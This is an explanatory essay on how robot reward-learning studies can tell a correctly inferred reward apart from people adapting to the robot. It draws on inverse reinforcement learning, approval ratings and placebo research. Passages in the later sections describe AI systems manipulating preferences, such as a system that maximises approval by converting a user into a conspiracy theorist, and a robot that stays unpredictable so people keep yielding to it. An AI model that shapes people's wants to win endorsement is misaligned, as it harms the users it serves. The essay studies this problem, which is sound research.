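# Study designs that separate correct reward learning from human accommodation to robots

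## Inferred rewards, approval ratings and human accommodation

Some robots learn what a person wants by watching that person do the task. For example, a robot arm in a kitchen might carry cups from the counter to the table, past the person sitting there. The person first guides the arm through the trip by hand a few times. A fast trip brings the cup close to the person's face, and a wide, careful one takes longer. From these demonstrations, the arm's software estimates how this person trades speed against distance from the cup, and the arm then makes the trip on its own. After two weeks, the person rates the arm 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire.

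That 6 could mean that the software got the trade-off right. It could also mean that the person has got used to the arm and now leans back when the cup comes, or no longer minds. The difference matters because an arm with the wrong trade-off may do badly when someone moves the table or hands it a pan of soup, and the person's habits won't help much then. Whether a study can separate the two explanations depends on whom the researchers ask, about which robot, and when.

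### From demonstrations to a reward

The software's estimate is a reward function, a rule that scores how good each behavior or outcome is. The robot tries to maximize this score. The standard way to get a reward function from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as searching for the reward parameters that best explain what the expert did. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that scores highly.

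An engineer begins by choosing features, which are measurable properties of a trip. For the cup these could be speed and clearance (distance from the person), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Write ξ for a whole trip and Φ(ξ) for its feature scores. The reward is then a weighted sum,

R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁ × speed + w₂ × clearance,

and learning what the person wants comes down to learning the two weights in w.

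People demonstrate imperfectly, especially with a clumsy robot arm, so the software can't treat each demonstration as the best possible trip. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) make the common assumption that people are more likely to demonstrate trips with higher rewards. The probability of trip ξ given weights w, P(ξ | w), is proportional to exp(β w·Φ(ξ)), where β measures how reliably the person shows what they want. The software starts by treating every set of weights as equally plausible, then raises the probability of those that make the observed demonstrations likely.

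Suppose only two trips are possible, a fast one that scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for clearance, and a wide one that scores 0.4 and 0.8. A hurried person might put a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on clearance, and a cautious person 0.3 and 0.7. The hurried weights give the fast trip a reward of 0.76 and the wide trip 0.48, while the cautious weights give them 0.41 and 0.68. With β at 5, a hurried person would demonstrate the wide trip about 20% of the time and a cautious person about 79% of the time. If the software starts with even odds, one demonstration of the wide trip raises the probability it assigns to "cautious" to 80%, and three raise it above 98%.

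The last step is optimization, in which the robot searches for the behavior that scores highest under the inferred reward, usually by trial and error in simulation, and then carries it out. Other versions of the method find the weights differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that adjusts the weights until the robot's trips have the same average feature totals as the person's.

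### Why the demonstrations don't settle the reward

Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere. Every trip is then equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal. Doubling all the weights also leaves the best trip unchanged.

A less obvious family of lookalikes modifies the original reward by giving each position of the cup an arbitrary value h. Whenever the cup moves, the modified reward adds the (discounted) value of the new position and subtracts the value of the old one. Along any trip these changes cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the trip began, so the ranking of trips stays the same. No number of demonstrations can distinguish such a reward from the original. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial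 Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove results of this kind for several types of data. They add that the ambiguity is often harmless, since it doesn't matter which reward the robot has if every reward that fits the data leads to the same behavior in the intended use.

Ambiguity between lookalike rewards stops being harmless when the surroundings change. Rawat and Rust write these rewards using terms that depend on where each movement led, on average, in the original surroundings. With a heavier load or a looser joint, the same movement leads somewhere else and the terms no longer cancel, so two rewards that once produced identical cup-carrying can produce different cup-carrying. As a partial remedy, Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines the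 reward up to a constant, but home users rarely provide such observations. An engineer can also exclude most of the lookalikes by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of two features, speed and clearance. If the person actually minds the noise of the motor, however, the weights on those features will reflect that dislike instead.

With simulated users, researchers can check whether the robot has learned the correct reward. They choose the true reward weights, generate demonstrations from them, and compare the learned weights with the originals. They can't make this comparison with a real person, because they can't observe the person's true weights directly and the person couldn't state them either.

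One way around this is to assign people a preference. In the first experiment of *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), ten participants pushed on a robot arm to correct the way it carried a cup, for example when it held the cup too high above the table. The researchers could not directly observe participants' own preferences, so they chose the "true" objective and showed everyone the desired path beforehand. Participants rated how well the robot had understood what they wanted on a 7-point scale, giving the learning robot 5.10 on average and a robot that ignored their corrections 1.70. Because participants were told what to want, an experiment like this can show that an algorithm recovers an assigned goal from human pushes, but not whether it would recover a participant's own goal.

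### What approval ratings measure

Most user studies fall back on endorsement, meaning a person's approval of the robot's behavior as shown by a rating, a choice or continued use. Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a physical Fetch robot, a mobile machine with a seven-joint arm, to reach for a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant trained it twice, once through inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations and once with the researchers' own system, DemPref, which used one demonstration and then the participant's answers to 15 questions about which trajectories they preferred. The robot learned to act on each inferred reward and performed three trajectories for each. The participants then rated statements such as "The robot did what I wanted" from 1 to 7 and said which version of the robot had done better. They favored DemPref (p = 0.02).

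That result is believable, largely because the failures were easy to see. In many cases the arm trained on demonstrations alone never tried to reach the target. It had learned to weight collision avoidance too heavily, which did little harm in the training layout but kept it from moving in a test layout where the block was closer. People don't get used to a robot that doesn't move, at least not within one session. Ratings are much weaker evidence when both robots do the job and the question is whether one passes ten centimeters too close. The researchers had also told participants the goal, so "what I wanted" again partly meant the goal they had been assigned.

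Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to recording what each person wanted. They tested a rule under which a robot stops asking for demonstrations once it is confident that it would lose little under the rewards that remain plausible. Eleven participants taught a simulated agent in two small worlds. In the grid world, the experimenters supplied the reward. In the driving world, participants wrote down their own weights for three lanes, collisions and dirt patches before demonstrating anything. After each round, they saw the learned behavior and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their intended policy or reward. The new rule averaged 4.31 in the grid world and 4.15 in driving, compared with 3.00 to 4.00 for two simpler rules, but the differences were not statistically significant.

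Having participants write down the reward first is an improvement because it fixes a standard before the robot can influence it. The standard is still imperfect. About 8% of the driving demonstrations were suboptimal by the weights that the same participants had just written. They may have made mistakes while demonstrating, or the weights may have been a poor description of what they cared about, and the study provides no way to tell which.

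Ratings can also reflect things other than the learned reward. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) compares ways of choosing which robot trajectories to show people for ranking. Infogain picks the trajectories whose ranking would be most informative, while CMA-ES-IG also steers its suggestions toward what the user has liked so far. With simulated users, Infogain's learned weights were slightly closer to the truth in all four robot tasks. But when 14 people taught robots to hand over objects and make expressive gestures, they ranked CMA-ES-IG first and Infogain last, with average scores of 1.48 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers' explanation is that people could see CMA-ES-IG's suggestions improving but could not see Infogain's progress. How accurately either method learned these people's rewards is unknown, and they were ranking the experience of teaching as much as the outcome,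 so their ranking does not show which method learned rewards better.

### Even an answer key can mislead

Knowing a user's true reward weights may not be enough to evaluate reward learning. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) examine simulated users, whose true weights are known, and find that the two usual kinds of score can both fail to indicate how good the learned behavior is.

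Parameter-based scores compare the learned weights with the true ones. The most common is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, which equals 1 for a perfect match. Reward-based scores measure how much reward the user's true weights give to the behavior that the robot would choose.

In their example, a small vehicle trades path length against jerkiness. The user weights the two equally, at (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4), so both have an alignment of 0.98. On one route the best achievable reward is −5.84; A's path earns −5.92 and B's earns −6.36. With a different destination the best is −3.39, which B matches, while A gets −3.56. The alignment score doesn't reflect the difference in reward on either route, and ranking the estimates by their reward on the first route gives the wrong order for the second.

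This happens because behavior does not change smoothly with the weights. The same path can stay best over a range of weights, and then a tiny further change sends the robot around the other side of an obstacle. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss in reward has no upper limit for any alignment below 1, and that a high relative reward in training does not guarantee a relative reward above zero in a new test. These are worst-case results. In their simulations of three planning problems, the average correlation between alignment and reward was 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between training and test rewards was 0.44 and 0.48 in two of the problems but 0.80 in the third, a drink-serving arm.

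Part of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's argument also applies to human ratings, which they do not study. Someone who watches the arm carry cups across one kitchen and rates it 6 is in effect giving a reward-based score for a single layout. Even if the rater is perfectly consistent and has not adjusted to the robot at all, we can infer little from that rating about how the arm would perform in another kitchen.

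### What counts as accommodation

An inferred reward is correct, in the sense used from here on, if it ranks behaviors as the person does by a stated standard: the person's ranking before using the robot, after using it, or on informed reflection. Accommodation is any change in the person, caused by dealing with the robot, that alters endorsement without making the reward more correct by the chosen standard. It takes several forms:

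- Motor practice: the person learns when to lean back and where to take hold of the cup.
- Changed strategy: the person reorganizes the task around the arm, for instance by moving the chair out of its path.
- Changed teaching: the person demonstrates what the arm seems able to pick up instead of what they want from it.
- Changed preference: close, fast passes bothered the person in the first week, and by the tenth they would choose them.
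- Lowered standards: the person would still choose a wider trip, but now gives a 6 to one that used to earn a 4.
- Approval from believed learning: the person rates the arm higher because they think it learned from them, whether or not it did.

People need little evidence to believe that a robot has learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews studies in which scripted behavior and well-timed gaze led people to infer learning and adapt their demonstrations, even though nothing in the robot had updated.

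People can change how they teach a robot without accommodating it. Unpracticed teachers often teach poorly, and Sena and Howard (2019) found in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* that guidance raised people's teaching efficiency by roughly 169 to 180% relative to unguided teaching. If the person in the kitchen learns to give clearer demonstrations and the arm ends up with a better estimate of what they wanted all along, the higher rating is justified. It is also justified if practice only helps the person notice what the arm was already doing right, provided their later judgment is the standard.

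Changed preference is the hardest case because whether the robot has learned correctly depends entirely on which of the person's preferences it is judged against. The cup-carrying arm passes too close by the person's ranking in the first week, but does what they want by their ranking in the tenth. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem for AI systems that can influence the preferences they serve. It compares eight definitions of serving such a person well, and finds that all eight either tend to permit influence that people wouldn't want or are too averse to risk. Any standard for the cup-carrying arm will face the same difficulty, but researchers can at least commit to one before they collect the ratings.

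## What a study must compare to tell the explanations apart

Suppose first that the person's preferences hold still, so that there is only one standard of correctness to worry about. The kitchen arm's 6 out of 7 could still have several sources. A simple model adds them up:

rating = 4 + m + a + b

The 4 is what this person would give an unfamiliar arm that runs someone else's reward and that, as they know, never learned from them. The other terms are extra points:

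- m, because the arm runs this person's correct reward;
- a, because the person has practiced with this arm, and so leans back in time, has moved the chair, or has come to expect less;
- b, because the person believes that the arm learned from them.

In an invented example, four people all give a 6 to their own-reward robot, meaning a robot that acts on the reward inferred from the person who rates it. The first person has an arm with the right reward (m = 2). The second has only had practice (a = 2), and the third only believes that the arm learned (b = 2). For the fourth, the reward is partly right and practice adds the rest (m = 1, a = 1). If the study collects no other rating, researchers cannot tell these people apart.

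A study can include a fixed-reward control, a robot whose reward does not depend on the rater's demonstrations. Each person practices equally with the control and with their own robot, whose reward does depend on their demonstrations, and then rates both. What people believe about the control affects what this comparison measures. Another comparison uses only the person's own robot and subtracts the rating at first contact from the rating after practice.

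| Source of the 6 | Lead over a control that people know is fixed | Lead over a control that people believe learned from them | Gain from practice on the own-reward robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward (m = 2) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Practice (a = 2) | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Belief (b = 2) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Mixture (m = 1, a = 1) | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
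| The difference equals | m + b | m | a |

When people know the control is fixed, the believer gets the same score as the person whose robot is right. When people think both robots learned from them, belief raises both ratings by the same amount, so the difference between them is m. Subtracting the second column from the first gives b.

### How much belief can add

*Physical Interaction as Communication*, in which participants pushed on a robot arm to correct it, made the first kind of comparison. Participants could feel which arm did not learn from their pushes (one commented that the learning arm "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about"), so the gap between the two arms' ratings is m + b. Here m was almost certainly not zero, because the learning arm also matched the assigned behavior better and took less effort to correct. A study of people's own preferences has no assigned behavior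 to check against, so the size of b matters more.

People can believe a system is adapting to them when it isn't. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave everyone the same 20 word puzzles and varied only the description. Participants rated how well the puzzles had adapted to them on a 7-point scale. The average was 3.54 among people who expected no adaptation, 4.30 among those who thought the difficulty followed their errors, and 4.00 among those who thought an AI was reading their stress through the webcam. In a second experiment, 75 people worked under both the webcam description and the one with no adaptation. Their ratings of their own performance, averaged across expectations beforehand and judgments afterwards, were 1.4 points higher under the webcam description, but they solved 61% of the puzzles under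 both.

A much larger effect appeared when people had no results to judge by. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2020), 48 people watched a virtual coach teach simulated robots sports such as boxing and rowing. None of the robots ran a learning algorithm. Viewers rated the chance of mastering the skill at 2.02 out of 7 for a motionless robot and 5.73 for one that followed the coach with its gaze and copied some of the movements. The viewers had not taught the robots themselves and never saw them attempt the sport alone. Someone who has been served tea by a robot arm for two weeks has better evidence, so b is probably smaller there. But even the gaps of 0.46 and 0.76 points in perceived adaptation that Kosch and colleagues found could account for a modest lead over a control.

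Giving people the same belief about both robots usually takes some deception. The person demonstrates to both, and the software discards one set of demonstrations. People seem to believe such stories. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, told 60 participants that a scripted arm was learning from their corrections in real time, and explained the deception afterwards. But if a person demonstrated wide trips and the control keeps coming close, they may conclude that it learned nothing, which brings some of b back into the comparison. Researchers should at least ask participants how much they think each robot learned.

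### When the parts don't add up

The subtractions in the table assume, among other things, that the control has no share of m. If the control's fixed reward happens to suit the person fairly well, the lead measures only how much better the learned reward is than the fixed one, so the lead can be small even when the learned reward is entirely correct.

The own-reward and control conditions must also involve equal practice. People often spend more time with an own-reward robot because they teach it and watch it improve. If that extra time raises a by one point relative to the control, the own-reward robot's lead overstates m by one point.

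The rating scale's maximum of 7 can also hide part of a difference. A person with m = 2 and a = 2 would give the own-reward robot an 8 if they could. Instead, they give it a 7 and the practiced control a 6, so a true difference of two points appears as only one.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the effects add up. Medical researchers face the same problem with drugs and placebos, and some have tested it with a balanced placebo design, which varies what people receive and what they are told independently. In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) injected volunteers' jaw muscles with painful salt water, with or without the painkiller lidocaine, and either told them they were getting a painkiller or did not. They measured pain as the area under each person's pain curve. Unannounced lidocaine lowered this area by about 4,650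 units on average, and a sham painkiller lowered it by about 1,630. If the effects added up, announced lidocaine would have lowered it by about 6,280, but the actual reduction was only 5,455.

An ordinary placebo-controlled trial subtracts the sham effect from the effect of the announced drug. Here, that would give lidocaine an effect of about 3,830 units, 18% less than its effect when people didn't know they were receiving it. The announced drug's effect was smaller than the sum of the sham and hidden-drug effects, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, 46 people), so its size is uncertain. A robot study that matches participants' beliefs makes the same subtraction and could underestimate m for the same reason.

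With robots, an interaction between the reward and practice seems at least as likely. Suppose that the right trip for one person ends with a short pause beside their left hand. At first contact the pause looks like hesitation and earns nothing. After practice the person takes the cup during the pause without looking up from the newspaper, and is delighted. The control never pauses there, so practice with it earns nothing either. Assume that the person believes both arms learned and that b is zero. The ratings are then:

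| | First contact | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Own-reward robot | 4 | 6 |
| Fixed-reward control | 4 | 4 |

The lead after practice is 2, so the earlier table would give m = 2. The gain from practice is also 2, so it would give a = 2. Together these add up to 4, but the rating is only 2 points above the baseline. Those 2 points require both the right reward and the practice, so there is no sensible way to divide them between the two.

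The opposite can also happen. The own-reward robot might be rated 6 both before and after practice, while the control rises from 4 to 6 as the person learns to lean out of its way. The lead after practice and the own-reward robot's gain from practice would then both be 0. A researcher who looked only at those two numbers would find no benefit from the correct reward, although it spared the person from having to lean away. A study should therefore collect all four ratings, even though this makes it longer and raises the problem of carryover, the effect of the first robot on how people use or rate the second.

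### Whose ranking counts

The model also assumes that m refers to a single correct reward, but a person whose preferences change has more than one.

The four ratings above (4 and 6 for the own-reward robot, 4 and 4 for the control) could also have a different explanation. Suppose the arm wrongly learned to pass close, and over ten weeks the person came to prefer that, so its rating rose from 4 to 6. The control's rating stayed at 4 because the person disliked its jerky trips throughout. In the example with the pause, practice helped the person see what the arm was already doing right. Here the arm was wrong by the person's original ranking, and the person's preference changed. A control that made the wide trips the person first wanted would separate the two explanations, because its rating should fall over the ten weeks if the person's taste changed.

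*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* provides a notation for this. It replaces a single reward R with a family of rewards R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate an action. The machine's actions can change θ, so anyone judging its behavior over a whole period has to choose which θ's reward to use. Three of the paper's eight notions of alignment correspond to the standards a robot study could use.

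The **earlier-self** comparison scores every action by R_θ₀, the person's reward at the start. For the arm, researchers would record how the person ranks possible trips before first contact and check the learned reward against that ranking. The robot then gets no credit for changing the person's mind, but the score also ignores anything the person learns. An arm held to the first week's ranking would go on making slow, wide trips for someone who stopped minding close ones long ago. The paper calls this kind of result reward lock-in. It also borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, an assistant faithful to that ambition pushes him into it, and he turns out to hate the life.

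The **later-self** standard scores every action by the reward function the person has at the end. Ratings collected after practice use this standard, whether or not the researchers intended it. In its favor, people often judge better with experience. Its drawback is that it always counts successful influence as success. In the paper's main example, Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but he rates it at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist, so the system gets the best score by converting him.

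**Informed reflection.** Every action is scored by a reward θ* that someone has chosen as the right one, for instance what the person would want after trying the alternatives, learning how often each trip spills, and taking time to think. The paper calls this the privileged reward. It may be the best of the three, but someone has to decide which information and experiences count. That decision is especially awkward in a robot study, because trying the alternatives means practicing with robots, which is one of the things that might have changed the person's preferences. As Parfit's poet shows, pursuing a privileged reward can also lead a person away from the state of mind that favored it.

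Another of the eight notions is meant to avoid choosing between versions of the person. The machine may choose only among behaviors that every version would find at least as good as having no machine. In the conspiracy example, the only such option is to do nothing. A robot arm following this rule might have to leave the cup on the counter.

Whether a changed ranking deserves respect may depend on why it changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that when moral judgments shift between sessions, the later answers deserve more weight if they reflect better-formed preferences, and that a designer might rightly ignore other changes. In the cup example, people have a good reason to accept closer trips if they have learned that the arm never spills, but a poor one if they have given up on ever getting a wide trip. Both reasons produce the same new rating, so researchers would have to ask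 people why they changed their minds, and people may not know.

A study can report more than one standard. If the learned reward matches the person's rankings from both before first contact with the arm and after practice, most of the difficulty disappears. If it matches only the later ranking, the study has found that the arm suits the person as they are now, which is a weaker result.

### Demonstrations already shaped by the robot

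So far the robot learned first and the person adjusted afterwards. The order can also be reversed, and this is the hardest case.

A cautious person might get an arm whose default setting makes fast, close trips. After a few weeks, they lean back automatically, so when they demonstrate what they want, they guide the arm along the fast trip three times. Using the earlier numbers for hurried and cautious people, the software then assigns a 98% probability that this person is hurried. The inference is correct given the demonstrations, since a hurried person would probably have given the same ones.

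The newly trained arm then passes every test in the first table. The person gives it a 6 at once because they are already used to close trips, so the gain from practice is 0. A control with some other reward gets a 4, even if the person believes that it learned from them, so the lead is 2. These numbers match those for a correct reward. The reward does fit the person's preferences, but the default setting had already changed those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want.

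People's demonstrations may change even when their preferences haven't. The person may still want distance from the cup but now get it by leaning, in which case the arm will bring the cup too close once the chair is against a wall. Or they may have stopped asking for wide trips because they decided the arm can't manage them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, show that the preferences people express can change while the reward stays the same. They fixed the reward in a driving game, with points for coins and for reaching a goal, and asked people which of two short drives they preferred. Training people to judge drives by the points collected, or by how good the decisions were, shifted their choices toward the rule they had learned.

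A robot's track record can have a similar effect on the data. The scripted arm in the experiment by Wang and colleagues was set to succeed on 75% of trials for some participants and 25% for others. People who supervised the poor robot left 11.3% of its impending failures uncorrected, compared with 2.8% for the good robot. They also made fewer needless corrections, 2.0% against 9.8%. The researchers had predicted the reverse, and suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Many algorithms treat the absence of a correction as approval, so they would count more of the poor robot's failures as what the person wanted.

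One might hope that regular retraining would undo the damage. Whether it does depends on how strongly people adjust. Say that the person originally puts a weight of 0.3 on speed, and that living with an arm whose speed weight is r moves the weight in their demonstrations to

0.3 + k(r − 0.3),

where k is the share of the gap that they close. The arm starts at 0.8. If k is 0.5, the first retraining brings it to 0.55, the second to 0.425, and further rounds bring it back toward 0.3. A study that trained the arm only once would stop at 0.55. If k is 1, the person demonstrates whatever the arm already does, and it stays at 0.8 forever. An arm that started at 0.3 would have stayed there just as contentedly, which is why it helps to start robots from opposite rewards.

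*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies this kind of loop for predictive models in general. It calls a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that people produce in response to it, and proves that retraining converges to a stable model when people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites the result that a stable model may not perform best once its effect on people is taken into account. An arm that stops changing when it is retrained may therefore still have learned the wrong reward.

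The loop is easiest to see in a task with known answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether arrays of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers classified 65% as sad. New participants then answered for each array before seeing the network's answer. Their rate of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% at baseline to 61.4% in the last block. A network trained on those late answers would have agreed closely with its users. We can call the shift an error only because the experimenters knew how many arrays were sad, and there is no known correct answer for how close a cup should pass.

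People may not return to their earlier judgments after the machine is removed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people who had worked with a biased AI on simulated medical diagnoses kept making its mistakes after the help ended. If preferences about robots behave similarly, researchers who want a person's original ranking have to record it before that person meets any robot, including the one with the default setting.

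## Evidence that people adjust to robots and to reward learners

Adding a practice term to the rating model assumes that people change when they deal with a robot. They do, sometimes within minutes. They steer differently, teach the robot differently, and follow its plan or learn to block it. Over a month, they can also come to like a machine more or less. Most researchers who documented these changes recorded what people did but not whether they approved, so there is better evidence that people adjust than there is about how adjusting affects their ratings.

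### Steering around the robot's help

In a shared control system, software estimates where a person is trying to go and adds its own commands to theirs. The method is much like inverse reinforcement learning, in that a joystick movement raises the probability of the goals that would explain it. The calculation usually assumes that people steer the same way with help as without it. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested that assumption in two studies.

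In the first, 24 people used the arrow keys to pop on-screen bubbles with a ball that moved too fast to control well. Each person played for one minute in each of three settings, and the order varied between players. Under direct control, the keys controlled the ball. Under assistance, the program averaged the player's command with its own. Under "guided autonomy", the program moved the ball by itself and used the keys only to infer which bubble the player wanted.

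Players popped more bubbles with more help, and they also played differently. Ten described steering in a general direction under assistance, compared with three under direct control. One "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". Under guided autonomy, ten described pressing keys roughly at random, compared with one under direct control. The recorded key presses also differed between all three settings, so the players' behavior changed as well as their descriptions of it. Random key presses are poor evidence of a player's goal, but the program still used them to infer it.

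In the second study, the researchers deliberately made the help wrong. Passers-by at a university tried to lower a robot arm onto one of two cups of candy, while the program pulled the arm toward three points around the cups, none of them above a cup. Thirty people made eight attempts each. They grabbed a cup in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight. The researchers adjusted the difficulty after the fourth attempt, so the success rates of the two halves can't be compared. Within each half, people did slightly better on the last two attempts than on the first two, which added up to 0.3 more successes per person (p < 0.03). Many had watched others play before their turn, so the study probably understates how much there was to learn.

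Beating the program takes a particular kind of steering. At the starting difficulty, the arm's velocity was

0.5 × person's command + 0.5 × program's command,

so to hold the arm still above a cup, the person had to push exactly as hard as the program in the opposite direction. Software that expects people to steer straight for their goals will take this as a sign that the person wants something on the far side of the cup. The kitchen arm could produce the same error. If it tends to drift toward someone's face, and they have learned to push it away early, part of each push only cancels the drift. Software that ignores this will infer that they want more distance than they do.

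A before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret if the robot changes along with the person. *One Body, Two Minds* (Koczy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by varying the order in which participants used three versions of the robot's gripping software. Forty-four people with two working hands wore a robotic hand on the left forearm. It closed by itself around a tool when the wearer brought it near enough, and the wearer then nodded to switch the tool on or shook their head to let go. After five to ten minutes of practice, everyone did the same five tasks three times, including drilling a board, lighting candles and scooping ice cream. Each round used a different version of the software, and each version came first, second and third about equally often.

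The average time for the five jobs fell from 306 seconds in the first round to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. Better software can't explain the fall, since every round had the same mix of software versions. The fastest and slowest versions differed by only 31 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The software did affect how many jobs participants completed, which was about 94% with the best version and 84 to 85% with the other two.

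Some of the speed-up probably came from learning the jobs and the layout of the room, which would have happened with any hand. People probably had not finished adjusting after two rounds, even though the improvement from the second round to the third was not statistically significant. Four people with more experience, including the hand's developer, kept practicing in a competition and cut their average time to 58 seconds. Wearers of exoskeletons also need more practice than a short session allows.

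### Yielding and resisting

People can also drop their own plan and follow the robot's. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), 69 online participants helped a robot called HERB carry a table through a door. They clicked to turn the table one way or the other and watched a video of the result. If HERB chose the other direction, the table did not move. All had said beforehand that they preferred to finish with the robot facing away from the door. HERB's software gave a higher score to facing the door, because its sensors could then detect the way out.

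The researchers compared three versions of the robot:

- A fixed robot never gave way. All of its partners adopted its plan, since they could not finish otherwise.
- A mutually adaptive robot insisted at first but gave way to people who held out. Of its 23 partners, 13 adopted its plan.
- A cross-trained robot carried the table once, then swapped roles with the person and updated its reward function from what they did. Of its 23 partners, 6 finished the robot's way.

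The cross-trained robot is the closest to an own-reward robot. Before the six people who ended up with its plan demonstrated anything, they had carried the table with the robot while it pursued its own goal. They presumably then demonstrated something like what they had just seen. If so, the robot learned accurately from demonstrations that it had already influenced, as in the example of the cautious person whose arm came with a fast default setting.

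We can't tell whether anyone's preference changed, since the participants may only have wanted to finish. Their original preference may also have been weak, because the researchers had encouraged it by telling them the table already leaned that way.

The mutually adaptive robot represented each partner's willingness to yield as a number, α, the probability that someone who sees the robot following a different plan will switch to the robot's plan at the next step. In a separate test, 65 people met the robot in a hallway and had to agree with it on who would pass on which side. About half switched sides. The robot's estimate of α averaged 0.85 for the people who switched and 0.07 for those who didn't, so most people yielded either readily or hardly at all, and an average amount of accommodation would describe few of them.

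Repetition also didn't lead most of the people who held out to yield. When 43 people carried the table again with a robot that had kept no information about them, everyone who had yielded the first time did so again, but only 13% of the others switched. In another experiment, 58 people did the table task and then the hallway task. Of those who had held out at the table, 79% held out again, and several explained that they had already seen HERB give way. Half of those who had yielded at the table insisted on their own side in the hallway.

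Drivers also learned to insist on their own way. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people share a simulated road with an autonomous car whose software tried to slow them down, for example by pulling in front of them. Forty-five people chose their moves online and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the car 36 times in total across a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. To separate learning to drive from learning about the car, the researchers had participants practice on empty roads until they scored like experts.

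At first the car often succeeded, but by the last encounters the online participants yielded significantly less on the highway and at the intersection. They hardly ever yielded at the roundabout, even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The ten drivers got further along all three roads by the end than at the beginning.

Participants earned points for making progress, so their goal stayed the same throughout. Only their expectations of the car changed. A reward learner might infer that they were patient if it used only their first few drives, or aggressive if it used only their last few.

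How long people keep yielding seems to depend partly on how well they can predict the robot. In a follow-up, 11 people crossed paths with a flying drone, 25 times with each of two versions. One version always backed off when the person came within a certain distance. The other switched at random between bold and cautious behavior and spent significantly less time backing off. In another follow-up, 20 people each drove 180 times alongside three versions of the autonomous car. The version that planned for the driver's adaptation kept slowing people down after the other two had lost their effect. Drivers also found it harder to predict and reported changing their own driving more. A robot can therefore keep people accommodating it by staying hard to predict, whether or not it gives them what they want.

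### Learning to teach the robot

People also adjust what they show a robot. In Hou and Eiben (2025), *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, 26 people taught a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle to a target. They first chose ten starting positions that they thought would help the robot most, and demonstrated the task from each. Then the robot chose ten. For half the participants, it started near the target and moved gradually farther away, and for the other half, it chose the positions where it was most uncertain. Afterwards, all the participants chose ten positions themselves again.

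The researchers trained the robot separately on the demonstrations people gave before its requests and on those they gave after. In the group with gradually harder requests, the later demonstrations raised the robot's success rate by a median of 15 percentage points. In the other group, the median gain was zero. Seven of the 13 people in the first group said they had changed their strategy, compared with five of 13 in the second. When everyone then taught a version of the task with an extra obstacle, the robot's median success rate was 45% for the first group and zero for the second.

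This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in teaching. The two groups' robots used different learning algorithms, and the second group's succeeded only about 40% of the time on the original task even with an expert's demonstrations. Some people in that group may therefore have become better teachers even though their robot's performance didn't reflect it. The first group's better teaching improved the robot's performance on a fixed task, so it is not accommodation. But within only ten requests, people started choosing demonstrations to suit the learner, and in a home, such demonstrations may not reflect what the person wants.

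An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume a rule that connects those choices with what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose by the rule the algorithm assumes. They trained people to judge drives by points or by the quality of the decisions, and they also tried showing the relevant number next to each drive. Showing the number moved people's choices toward the matching rule, although nobody had told them to use the number.

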